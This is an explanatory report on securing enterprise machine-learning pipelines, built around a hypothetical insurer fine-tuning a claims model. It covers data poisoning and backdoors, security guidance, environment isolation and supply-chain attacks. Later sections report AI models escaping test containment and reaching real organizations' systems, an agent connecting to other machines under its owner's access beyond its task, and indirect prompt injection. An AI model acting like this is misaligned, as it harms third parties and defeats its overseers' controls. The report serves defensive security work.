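# Securing AI Development Environments and Validating Training Data in Enterprise Machine-Learning Pipelines

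## The machine-learning pipeline, what can be attacked in it and which guidance covers it

In machine learning, a program called a model learns rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a released model, and the systems that run those steps. Many companies outside the technology industry now run their own pipelines, often starting from a model that someone else trained.

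Securing a machine-learning pipeline means protecting the development environment and checking the data before a model learns from it. The development environment includes the accounts, machines, networks and tools people use to prepare data and to train and test models. Ordinary software security helps a lot with protecting the environment but much less with checking the data, because most programs don't change their behavior when someone edits an old record.

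An insurer, invented for illustration, wants a model to sort incoming claims into those it can pay at once, those an adjuster should review and those to investigate for fraud. It downloads an open-weight language model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behavior. The insurer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. That dataset has 1,000,000 text records. The insurer's own claim notes make up 700,000 of them, an outside vendor labeled another 200,000, and the remaining 100,000 come from public web pages about accidents, repairs and injuries.

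### From raw records to a released model

The work begins with collection, when the insurer exports notes from its claims system, receives the vendor's files and downloads the web pages. An intruder at this point could steal the notes, which hold names, bank details and medical histories. Altering the data can take less access than stealing it. Anyone who can edit one of the web pages can put text into the training set without access to the insurer's network. The internal notes also contain text from outside the company, because adjusters paste in what claimants write.

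Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Some poisoning only makes the model worse, but it can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a fraud ring might want an insurer's model to approve every claim that mentions a certain repair shop and handle all other claims normally so that nobody notices.

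The next stage is labeling, in which people attach the right answer to each record. The insurer's old notes already include the adjusters' decisions, its own staff label the web texts, and the vendor's workers label their 200,000. An attacker with a labeler's account can change the answers from "investigate" to "pay at once" without altering the text. The vendor also keeps a copy of whatever it worked on, so a thief can try the vendor if the insurer is well defended.

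Scripts then prepare the data by removing duplicates, masking names, converting everything to one format and setting aside some of the records as a test set, which the model does not see in training. Anyone who can change these scripts can poison all million records, and one changed line might quietly drop every fraud case that involves the repair shop. An accidental error could do the same damage. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) lists misconfigured data pipelines as a threat alongside poisoned training data and stolen weights.

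Fine-tuning brings almost everything of value together on one set of machines: the downloaded model, the prepared data, many software packages, and the passwords and keys that let the training job reach its storage. The packages and the downloaded model come from outside, so either may have been tampered with. A malicious package can run its own code with the job's permissions and send the keys elsewhere. A tampered model may contain a backdoor. Fine-tuning produces new weights, which a thief may want both because they were expensive to make and because a model can reveal pieces of its training data. Booth and colleagues recommend that organizations track which models learned from sensitive data and decide whether to limit access to those models to people who could already see that data.

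During evaluation the insurer runs the new model on the test set and counts its mistakes. An attacker who can write to the test set or the results file can make a bad model look good. One who can only read the test set can use it to adjust the poisoned training data until the damaged model passes. A backdoored model may well pass a test that nobody has tampered with, because none of the test records happens to contain the trigger.

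A model that passes goes into the model registry, which stores model versions and controls which of them the company may release. The obvious attack is to replace the approved file with another of the same name, or to mark a version as approved when nobody approved it. The registry is also a convenient target for theft because it holds every version in one place. The release step then copies the chosen version into the live claims system, and an attacker who controls that step can substitute a file there too.

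Once the model is in use, adjusters correct its mistakes, and the corrections become training data for the next version. Anyone who can submit false corrections can therefore poison the next model without breaking into anything. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises organizations to hold user feedback to the same security standards as the original training data.

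### Why altered data matters as much as altered code

Suppose a dishonest programmer at the insurer wants the company to pay claims from one repair shop without question. In a conventional claims program, the programmer would have to write that rule in code, where a reviewer could question it and delete it. With a machine-learning model, the programmer could instead add a batch of claim notes to the training data that name the shop and carry the label "pay at once". Training would turn those notes into small adjustments across a very large number of weights. The rule would then be in the model, but no line of code would state it, and a reviewer who opened the weights file would see only numbers.

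NSA and its partners point out that a model learns its decision rules from its training data, so anyone who can tamper with that data can change the rules. Booth and colleagues describe the same problem as a blurring of the traditional boundary between a system's code and its data. They also explain why existing programming tools don't fully solve it. A team can track versions of the source code that defines a model and rebuild from it as usual, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and it is hard to track every detail of the data collection, processing and training that produced them.

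A poisoned model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. A team can remove a malicious line of code and rebuild the program, but deleting a poisoned record after training doesn't change weights that already reflect it, so the team may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, if it kept one. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, says that developers who discover poisoned data will probably do so after training, "if at all". By then, other teams may have built on the damaged model, and NSA and its partners warn that bad data can compromise those later models too.

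The comparison has limits. Malicious code acts as soon as it runs, and its author knows what it will do. Poisoned data works only through what the model learns from it, so the attacker has to wait for a training run and can't be sure of the result. A malicious software package is therefore the better tool for a thief who wants the keys to the insurer's storage, but poisoned data may better suit a fraud ring that wants a lasting and deniable change in how the insurer treats certain claims. A company that puts all its effort into reviewing code remains exposed to that second kind of attack.

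### Four basic protections

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whatever the file's size, and changing a single label in the file produces a completely different hash. The insurer can compute the hash of the vendor's file on arrival and again just before training. If the two hashes differ, the file changed in between. The check fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the stored hash, because the new pair will match.

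Digital signatures address that weakness by showing cryptographically that the holder of a given key approved exactly this file. The vendor signs its delivery with a private key that only it holds, and the insurer verifies the signature with a matching public key that anyone may have. An attacker who alters the file can compute a new hash but can't produce a new signature without the private key. NSA and its partners advise organizations to sign the original version of a dataset and to have anyone who later revises it sign the revision.

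An artifact is any file the pipeline uses or makes, such as a dataset, a software package or a set of weights. Its provenance is the record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it afterward. For one of the insurer's web records, the provenance would include the page's address, the download date and the version of the script that cleaned the text. If the insurer later learns that someone tampered with a site one week, it can look up which of its 100,000 web records came from that site that week.

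Least privilege means giving each person, program or AI agent only the access its task needs. For example, the vendor's labelers can write labels but can't open the model registry, and the training job can read the dataset but can't change it. This limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password, though it doesn't prevent the theft.

These protections help keep data unchanged after a trusted party hands it over, but they don't show whether someone had already tampered with it. If one of the vendor's workers mislabels 500 records before the vendor signs the file, the hash will match, the signature will verify and the provenance record will correctly name the vendor. Finding those records requires inspecting the data itself.

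### Who has written guidance, and for whom

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF), a general set of practices for building software safely. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Version 1.1, published in February 2022, has no practice for checking training data.

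Booth and colleagues published NIST SP 800-218A in July 2024 to fill that gap. Four of the six worked at NIST, one at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and one at a private security firm. They call it a profile, meaning a version of the framework adapted to a particular use, and intend it to be used only with the SSDF.

The profile's treatment of the pipeline centers on three practices, which differ in how much of them is new:

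- PO.5 concerns environments. A team separates and protects each environment involved in development, including the one where it trains models. The authors adapted this practice from SSDF 1.1 and added a task on continuous monitoring.
- PS.1 concerns protection against theft and tampering. The authors widened an existing practice about code so that it covers data too, and they wrote separate new tasks for training data and for model weights.
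- PW.3 concerns the integrity of data before use, and all of it is new. A team analyzes the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before a model learns from it.

PW.3 is the practice that applies to the 500 mislabeled records. Its main task, analyzing the data, has the guidance's highest priority rating. The practice also recommends that teams document which data have no known provenance, since it isn't always possible to establish where data came from.

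The guidance is for producers of AI models, producers of software that uses those models, and organizations that acquire the finished systems. The insurer falls into more than one of these groups. It downloaded its language model rather than creating it, but the guidance counts fine-tuning as model development, so the insurer does part of a model producer's work. It also builds the claims software. The guidance allows for such overlaps and suggests that the parties agree on who is responsible for each practice and how each party will show that it did its part. The insurer can make such an agreement with its labeling vendor, but it will have a harder time making one with the developer of a model it downloaded.

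The profile doesn't cover running a model after release or most of data governance, so the insurer can't use it to determine whether training on seven hundred thousand customers' notes is lawful. Booth and colleagues also state that the profile is "not a checklist to follow" and expect organizations to choose the practices that suit their risks, so an organization can't pass or fail it. A vendor's claim to be "aligned with SP 800-218A" means little until the vendor lists which practices it adopted and explains why it left out the others.

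President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed NIST to write the profile as a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and very large general-purpose models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). NIST did not withdraw the profile, which it had developed under its responsibilities in a 2014 statute on federal information security, and its publications list gives the profile's status as "Final". The profile still uses some definitions from the revoked order, but this does not affect the practices.

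NIST is also writing overlays, which are sets of security controls for AI based on the large catalog of controls that many security departments already use. A 2026 update to the project lists SP 800-218A among the documents the overlays will draw on. One planned overlay covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which is close to what the insurer is doing. NIST (2025) has also described the value of a mapping between the control catalog and the profile's practices, which would let a company see which of its existing controls count toward the profile.

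The underlying framework is under revision. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) came out as a public draft on 17 December 2025, with comments open until the end of January. NIST planned to issue the final text by 31 March 2026, but when it updated its project page on 13 April, it still listed version 1.1 as the final one. Version 1.2 may have been finalized since, so a company that wants to name it in a contract should check first. The answer makes little difference to a data-checking program, because the draft's two new practices deal with continuous improvement and reliable software updates, and neither replaces PW.3.

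NSA's joint sheet, published in May 2025, is narrower and more practical. NSA and CISA wrote it with the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for organizations that use AI in their daily operations, particularly defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its advice on buying data from third parties and collecting it from the web also fits an insurer's situation closely, though insurers are not the most obvious audience. The sheet focuses on the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift, a change over time in the statistical properties of data. Unlike the NIST profile, it also covers data after release, during daily operation.

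ETSI, a European standards organization, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. Its technical committee on securing AI had published an earlier version as a technical specification that April. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard's 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. It covers systems built on deep neural networks, including generative AI, but does not apply to academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them.

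ETSI assigns duties by role, and one organization can hold several roles. The insurer is a Developer because that role includes anyone who adapts a model. It is also a System Operator because it runs the model in its own business, and a Data Custodian because it controls the permissions and integrity of the data. ETSI is clearer than the NIST profile about who has to do what. Its wording is also firmer, since many provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement in standards, while the NIST profile recommends or suggests.

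Even so, all of these documents are voluntary unless a contract or a law adopts them. The word "shall" binds an organization that claims to meet the standard, but the standard itself doesn't oblige anyone to make that claim. National endorsement makes EN 304 223 a national standard, not a statute.

US federal purchasing shows that a contract can turn advice into an obligation, and that the obligation can quickly be withdrawn. A 2022 policy required agencies to collect statements from software suppliers confirming that they followed secure-development practices drawn from the SSDF. Vought (2026), as director of the White House budget office, rescinded that policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling its processes "unproven and burdensome", and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era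 Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), interprets this to mean that agencies may still ask for the statements and rely on the SSDF, but no longer have to. A supplier's duties now depend on what each agency writes into its contract.

The NIST profile and the ETSI standard record the judgment of experienced people, gathered through workshops, public comment and committee work. Neither contains measurements of how much a given practice reduces the risk of a poisoned model. That is normal for security guidance, and a good reason to look at the experimental evidence for each control before paying for it. The insurer can write the terms it wants into its labeling contract without waiting for a regulator. For instance, it can require the vendor to sign every delivery, record who labeled what, and let the insurer inspect a sample before accepting the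 file.

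## Separating the development environment and controlling who and what can act in it

Most of the files worth protecting will sit on machines the insurer controls, so strict terms in its labeling contract are not enough. The insurer also has to decide where each kind of work happens and what each person and program can access from there. Setting these limits before anyone loads the data is much easier than taking access away from people who are used to having it.

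### Listing the assets and dividing the work

The procedure starts with an inventory, which ETSI requires to cover every asset and the connections between them. The insurer would list its three data sources, the preparation scripts, the weights, the registry, the machines, and every account or key that can reach any of these. People tend to skip the connections, but if someone gave a reporting tool read access to the whole claims archive two years ago, that tool is now a way into the training data.

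Machine-learning software is easy to leave off the list. For example, Ray, a free program that spreads training work over many machines, can be hard to find because people often install it as a package inside an AI environment and not as a conventional business application, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026). The insurer therefore has to search the package lists on its laptops and servers as well as its software register.

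The next step is to divide the work among four environments:

- Exploration is where data scientists look at samples and try out ideas, usually in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output.
- Training is where automatic jobs fine-tune the model on the full dataset, using code that a colleague has reviewed.
- Evaluation holds the test set and the scores.
- Release holds the model registry and the step that copies an approved version into the live claims system.

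In the NIST profile, Booth and colleagues give their highest priority to separating and protecting each environment (task PO.5.1). In a cloud service, the insurer could give each environment its own account, network and passwords, so that a stolen password for one doesn't open the others. Files then enter a more trusted environment only after passing an automatic check, called a promotion gate. Evaluation needs its own environment so that the people who train the model can't tune the data to the test set.

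ETSI's provision 5.2.2-3 also requires dedicated environments, and it allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. The insurer can keep its 100,000 public web texts anywhere, but its 700,000 claim notes and the vendor's 200,000 records have to stay in exploration and training. A breach would most likely happen innocently, when an engineer copies a few hundred real notes into the release environment to track down a fault. The test set holds the same kind of notes, but the insurer can keep it in evaluation because ETSI defines training data as data used to train a model, and the model never trains on the test set. Another provision still requires the insurer to protect those records from unauthorized access.

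The table shows one way for the insurer to assign access.

| User | Exploration | Training | Evaluation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Reads a masked sample, writes code | Submits reviewed jobs, reads their logs | Reads scores but not test records | None |
| Platform engineer | Configures systems | Configures systems; sees data only in an emergency, with approval | Configures systems | Configures systems, can't approve a model |
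| Model reviewer | None | Reads job records | Reads test records and scores | Approves a version together with a second person |
| Automatic job | None | Reads the dataset, writes new weights | Reads weights and test set, writes scores | Copies an approved version to the claims system |
| AI coding agent | Edits its own copy of the code, reads the masked sample | None | None | None |

The automatic jobs in the last three columns need three separate identities. If they shared one, an attacker who took over a training job could also write the model's test scores and release the model. Labelers don't appear in the table because they work through a labeling tool and need no account in any of the four environments.

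The platform engineer is the weak point because whoever configures the systems can usually change permissions too, and could grant themselves the access withheld in the table. The insurer can require a second person to approve permission changes, and can send the record of those changes to a system that the platform team doesn't run.

### Identities and short-lived credentials

The table works only if the systems can distinguish the users listed in it. When a team shares one account for training, the logs record a data scientist, a nightly job and a contractor who left last year under the same name. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of its overlay for predictive AI, applies least privilege to users, services, models and pipelines, so each job needs its own identity, just as each person does.

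Credentials, the passwords and keys that prove an identity, should also expire quickly. When the insurer's training job starts, an identity service can check which job it is and issue a key that lasts an hour. The key lets the job read one dataset and write to one folder, and the job renews it for as long as it runs. A thief who copies the key can use it for at most an hour, whereas a permanent key in a settings file works until somebody notices the theft. Short expiry doesn't help if the attacker controls the running job, because the job will keep renewing the key.

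People can work in a similar way by signing in with a second factor and receiving administrator rights for a few hours at a time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the AI developer made a comparable change that year, reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems containing model weights or customer data.

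An AI coding agent writes and runs code on its own in response to a written request. The quickest way to set one up is to run it under the login of the person who made the request, but then it can do everything that person can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which some of the company's staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests hadn't caught, paused access, and then replayed some of the situations with better monitoring. OpenAI reports that in one replay, the agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and started connecting to other machines under its owner's access, without a good reason. It also tried to get into machines belonging to other employees and failed, presumably because its owner had no rights there either. OpenAI judged the episode low in severity, but the agent had roughly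 the same access as its owner.

The insurer's agent should therefore have its own identity, with fewer rights than any of the staff who use it, and the logs should record both the agent and the person who gave it the task. The agent works on a copy of the code, and a person reviews each change before it reaches the training environment. Review can become a formality when an agent produces sixty changes a day, so the insurer might review the data-preparation scripts most closely, because they process every record.

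Another reason to limit the agent is that it reads text written by strangers. A claimant could include an instruction addressed to an AI system. ETSI lists this attack, indirect prompt injection, among the security risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Masking names won't remove the instruction, but an agent that can't reach the internet, the registry or the full dataset can disclose much less if it obeys.

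### Network traffic and the attacks on Ray

Attackers can take over a training system that a team puts on an open network, as happened with Ray. Ray accepts jobs through a web interface that doesn't require a password, because its developers designed it for closed networks and expect users to provide the isolation. Anyone who can reach the interface can run programs on the machines behind it. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* disclosed the resulting attacks in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. Criminals had used the servers to mine cryptocurrency and had stolen passwords and data from AI jobs as they ran.

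Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported a later, larger wave of attacks on Ray servers by a different group, which was attacking in early November 2025 and may have been active since September 2024. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, but by 10 November the group was distributing its malware from GitHub, another code-hosting site. The GitHub copy was taken down on 17 November, and the group put up another the same day.

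Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys researchers had set up to attract attackers. Both reports come from Oligo, which sells protection against this kind of attack. Even so, the underlying weakness isn't in doubt, because according to Ray's own documentation, users must enforce security outside the cluster.

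Installing updates would not have helped, because Ray's maintainers dispute that the open interface is a flaw and there is no corrected version to install. Oligo also found that most automatic scanners didn't flag it. To protect a Ray cluster, a company has to keep it on a network that outsiders can't reach. Inside the company, any laptop that can reach the interface can run a job, so the insurer should put a login in front of the interface and let only the training environment's own gateway connect to it.

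Outbound traffic should be restricted too, because attackers can use it to remove stolen data and malware often needs it to fetch instructions. The safest default is to block all outbound connections except those to a short list of destinations. The insurer's training jobs need to reach their storage, the identity service, the log collector and an internal store of approved packages, which the next section covers. They don't need the web, because a separate machine can download the 100,000 public pages. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default as part of its 2026 security work.

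The list has to be narrow to be useful. The ShadowRay attackers downloaded their tools from GitLab and GitHub, which many companies would readily approve, and their mining traffic used the same encrypted channel as ordinary web browsing. A rule permitting "web traffic" would have allowed all of it. The insurer should also approve only its own cloud storage accounts rather than the whole service, because an attacker can rent space there too.

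This control inconveniences the data scientists, who will find on the first day that some library won't install. If the insurer takes a week to answer each request, people will start working on their laptops, and the control will have made things worse. It's better to answer the same day and give every exception an owner and an end date.

### Secrets and workstations

Keys and passwords often end up in notebooks. A data scientist pastes in a database password to get something working, the notebook saves it along with the results, and a colleague copies the notebook. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring each environment for secrets stored as readable text. A scanner can look for strings formatted like keys and block the file before it enters the shared code repository. If a key gets into the repository anyway, the team has to revoke it, because deleting the line leaves the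 key in the file's history and in every copy.

It is better to keep the key out of the code and have the program request it from a secrets store when it is needed, under the program's own identity. Anthropic's guidance for companies that test its models is to go further and keep the model's access keys outside the test environment. The insurer could do the same for its coding agent by having a small relay service add the key to each request after the request leaves the agent's environment, so that the agent never holds a key it could leak.

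Task PO.5.2 covers workstations. Booth and colleagues rate it as medium priority and leave it unchanged from the general software framework. Ordinary hardening, including prompt updates, encrypted disks and no administrator rights for daily work, covers most of the task. But the tools that data scientists install can make a laptop unusually easy to attack. *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another flaw in Ray that let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine if the developer visited a malicious website while Ray was running. The laptop didn't have to be reachable from the internet, because the attack came through the developer's browser.

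Ray version 2.52.0 fixes this flaw. INCIBE's entry dates from 26 November 2025, and CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack on 17 August 2026. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal networks got three days to deal with it. A private insurer has no such deadline, but it could adopt one for any flaw on CISA's list. It could also have data scientists work on remote machines inside the exploration environment, so that their laptops display the remote screen but store no records.

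### Logging training jobs and registry changes

Task PO.5.1 also includes continuous monitoring of training activity and of changes to models in the registry. PO.5.3 adds monitoring of how software behaves in every part of the environment that hosts a model or its data, with an alert when activity passes a risk threshold. Booth and colleagues leave organizations to set the threshold. For the insurer, each training job's log entry would name the identity that started it, the version of the code, the hash of the dataset, the machines it used and the weights it produced. Four events seem worth an immediate alert:

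- a training job starts under a person's identity or from code that nobody reviewed;
- the dataset's hash differs from the approved one;
- a job tries to reach a destination that isn't on the approved list;
- a model version in the registry changes without a matching approval.

These events make good alerts because they are rare in a well-run pipeline, and people soon stop reading alerts that fire forty times a day. The blocked connections are especially useful, since a training job with a fixed list of destinations would not normally try to connect to any other.

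Logs are less reliable when they come from the system under attack. The ShadowRay attackers held processor use to about 60% to avoid attention. They also hid their use of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in training. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a process was occupying 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. The insurer should compare the dashboard with measurements from outside the cluster, such as the cloud provider's usage figures, and investigate any heavy power use when no job is scheduled.

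### Containment failures at AI companies in 2026

Several AI developers have tested these controls under much harder conditions by running models with strong hacking abilities inside them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

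The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. An outside partner had provided the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The models' instructions said there was no internet access, and neither company knew about the connection.

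In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April but didn't come to light until late July, and the fourth happened in January but didn't come to light until August. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

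Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. It now expects security tests to run without internet access by default and asks for that setting to be checked before every test. OpenAI went further, saying after a series of incidents that it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training, as Campbell (2026) reported in October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

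The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a halt order stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI had reason to work on the halt, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported in September that the company's kill switch had failed.

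These are mostly the companies' accounts of their own failures. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate with access to staff and transcripts.

Only part of this applies to an insurer. The Anthropic models were instructed to break into a target, ran without the safeguards included in the released versions, and worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The insurer's claims model sorts text and can't run commands, so only the coding agent is comparable, and its work is much more routine. Most companies also couldn't afford the full response. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing on the workloads it covers.

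Any company could make the same basic mistakes, though. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that 30-year-old cybersecurity fundamentals still decide the outcome. He writes for Sophos, which sells such security, but his argument fits Anthropic's case well, since everyone believed the environment was closed and nobody had checked. The insurer can check with a script that tries to contact an outside address at the start of every training job and lets the job proceed only if the attempt fails. The test takes seconds and would expose a recently changed firewall rule. If the vendor handles the insurer's records, the test should run in the vendor's environment too.

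Reading a sample of logs is a poor substitute for an alert. With only six such runs out of 141,006, a team that read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing even one. An automatic rule that flagged every outbound connection from a supposedly closed environment would have been far more likely to catch one.

Such a rule should be based on what an agent does and give little weight to its explanation. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have caught all the incidents except the most serious one, where the reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. For the insurer's coding agent, a monitor that uses network and file logs would be harder to mislead with an explanation.

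Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that a task is possible before setting it, because agents that can't complete a task often look for workarounds. OpenAI's agent with the missing resource did much the same. The insurer can tell its agent to stop and report when it lacks a permission, as long as the permissions still restrict the agent if it ignores the instruction.

The insurer should also practice halting jobs by starting a harmless one at a quiet time and timing how long it takes to stop it and cancel its credentials. It should find out who can do this overnight. OpenAI's rule, as eWeek describes it, is to halt a flagged process unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A fine-tuning job that can resume from its last saved state loses very little if a false alarm stops it, so an insurer with no night shift can let the system stop the job automatically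 and have staff investigate in the morning.

### Masked or real data, shared or dedicated machines

The remaining decisions are harder because each option has a drawback. One is whether data scientists should explore real claim notes or masked ones, with names and account numbers replaced. Masking limits the harm from a stolen laptop or a careless agent, and NIST's draft overlay includes a control on minimizing personal information in testing, training and research. But masking also removes signs of fraud, such as the same witness appearing in nine unrelated claims, because each mention becomes "[NAME]". Giving each person a consistent false name keeps the pattern but makes it easier to identify people from the details of their claims.

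Masking of free text is never complete either. If the insurer's 700,000 notes contain two names each and the masking program finds 99% of them, about 14,000 names remain. The masked set is therefore still confidential and belongs inside the exploration environment. A reasonable compromise is to explore masked data by default and let a few named people view real records in the training environment for a limited time, with a log of what they open. Some people need this access because often only someone who can read the whole note can see that a label is wrong.

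The choice between shared and dedicated GPUs is mostly about money. Shared machines sit idle less, and a single team can maintain them properly. But software that distributes jobs may not isolate them from one another. In the second ShadowRay campaign, attackers used Ray's normal scheduling features to run their program on every active machine in a cluster. If the insurer's marketing and claims teams share one Ray cluster, anyone who can submit a marketing job may be able to reach the claims data.

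The insurer can reduce the cost of dedicated machines by renting them only for the training run. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100, a widely used training GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour. Eight of them would cost $960 to $1,280 for a 40-hour fine-tuning job, compared with about $210,000 to $280,000 for a full year. Deleting the machines after the run also removes anything an intruder left on them. A company that trains every day can't save money this way and will probably want a shared cluster, with separate networks and storage keys for each team enforced outside the scheduling software.

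### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an administrator of the machine could then read it from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps the memory encrypted while a program runs and prevents the machine's owner from reading it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the software it has loaded. The insurer can keep the key to its dataset in a separate service that releases the key only if the hash matches that of the approved training program, so an altered program cannot decrypt the data.

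The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on how many GPUs work together. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured models answering requests and found a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models. Training on several GPUs can slow down far more, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt each message. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) found that each training step on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long. NVIDIA says that its newer Blackwell chips protect the links between GPUs at nearly full speed. A buyer should time its own job on the actual machines before signing a contract.

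The case for confidential computing is fairly weak for the insurer. The technology is most valuable when a company doesn't trust whoever runs the hardware. If the insurer already keeps its claims archive with the same cloud provider, and that provider can read the archive, hiding the data during 40 hours of training changes little. The case is stronger when two companies want to train on their combined records without showing them to each other. Confidential computing doesn't inspect the data, so a poisoned record will affect the model just as much inside protected hardware.

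### How strongly to guard the weights

RAND, a US research institute, has published a scale for this decision. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: skilled professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: organized criminal groups and insiders.
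- Level 4: the standard operations of the leading state hacking organizations.
- Level 5: those organizations' highest-priority operations.

RAND wrote for companies whose models could do great damage in the wrong hands, and such companies have since had to consider a wider range of threats. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its newest models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It also listed the danger that its own models might break out of its systems, which a ranking of human attackers doesn't cover.

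The insurer, by contrast, started from a model anyone can download, so a thief gains nothing by stealing it. The fine-tuned weights are worth more because they may reveal pieces of customers' claims, and because a fraud ring with a private copy could test invented claims until one passed. This points to level 2 as a minimum, with some level 3 measures, since organized fraud and dishonest employees are both normal problems for an insurer. Defenses against a foreign intelligence service would be a waste of money.

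Booth and colleagues offer a range of measures for protecting model weights. Under PS.1.3, a team keeps weights apart from training data, restricts access to them, and adds protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, machines with no network connection, or approval by several people. PS.1.1 recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, so that staff can send the model a claim and read the answer but can't copy the file. It also suggests considering a ban on all human access. The insurer could manage most of that because its automatic jobs already do everything that requires opening the file.

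Requiring two people to approve any change to a released model takes a few minutes per release and prevents a dishonest programmer from replacing the model file alone. Cutting the machines off entirely would be impractical for a model that has to handle live claims every day, and it wouldn't stop an insider.

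## Admitting outside software and pretrained models

Training jobs in a closed environment install their software from an internal store. The insurer writes very little software itself, so somebody has to decide which outside packages to admit. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much outside software an AI system can involve by examining 48 open-source projects that companies use in production. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages they need in order to run. Including the packages that those need in turn, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The insurer would use only part of this code, but still far more than its staff could read.

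The base model also comes from outside. Booth and colleagues suggest that organizations consider using an existing model before creating a new one. Under task PW.4.4, which they rate as high priority, the organization verifies the integrity, provenance and security of anything it acquires, and scans and tests it for malicious content before use.

### How one package can expose a cluster

A malicious Python package can run its code during installation. Two attacks in 2026 on LiteLLM, a free library, show how far the damage can spread. LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 AI services through one interface, and companies run it as a gateway that holds the keys to those services. The insurer might well build its coding agent's relay service on LiteLLM.

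In March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the malware collected credentials, spread through Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many machines) and left the attackers a way to run commands later. An engineer who installed the package just to try it could have given the attackers control of a Kubernetes cluster, if the engineer's machine had rights over it.

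Another malicious version, in October, ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program never used LiteLLM. Microsoft discovered this, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Training scripts are usually Python programs. If the insurer had included that version in its container image, the packaged software from which each training job starts, every job would have started the malware and exposed the key that gives the job access to the dataset.

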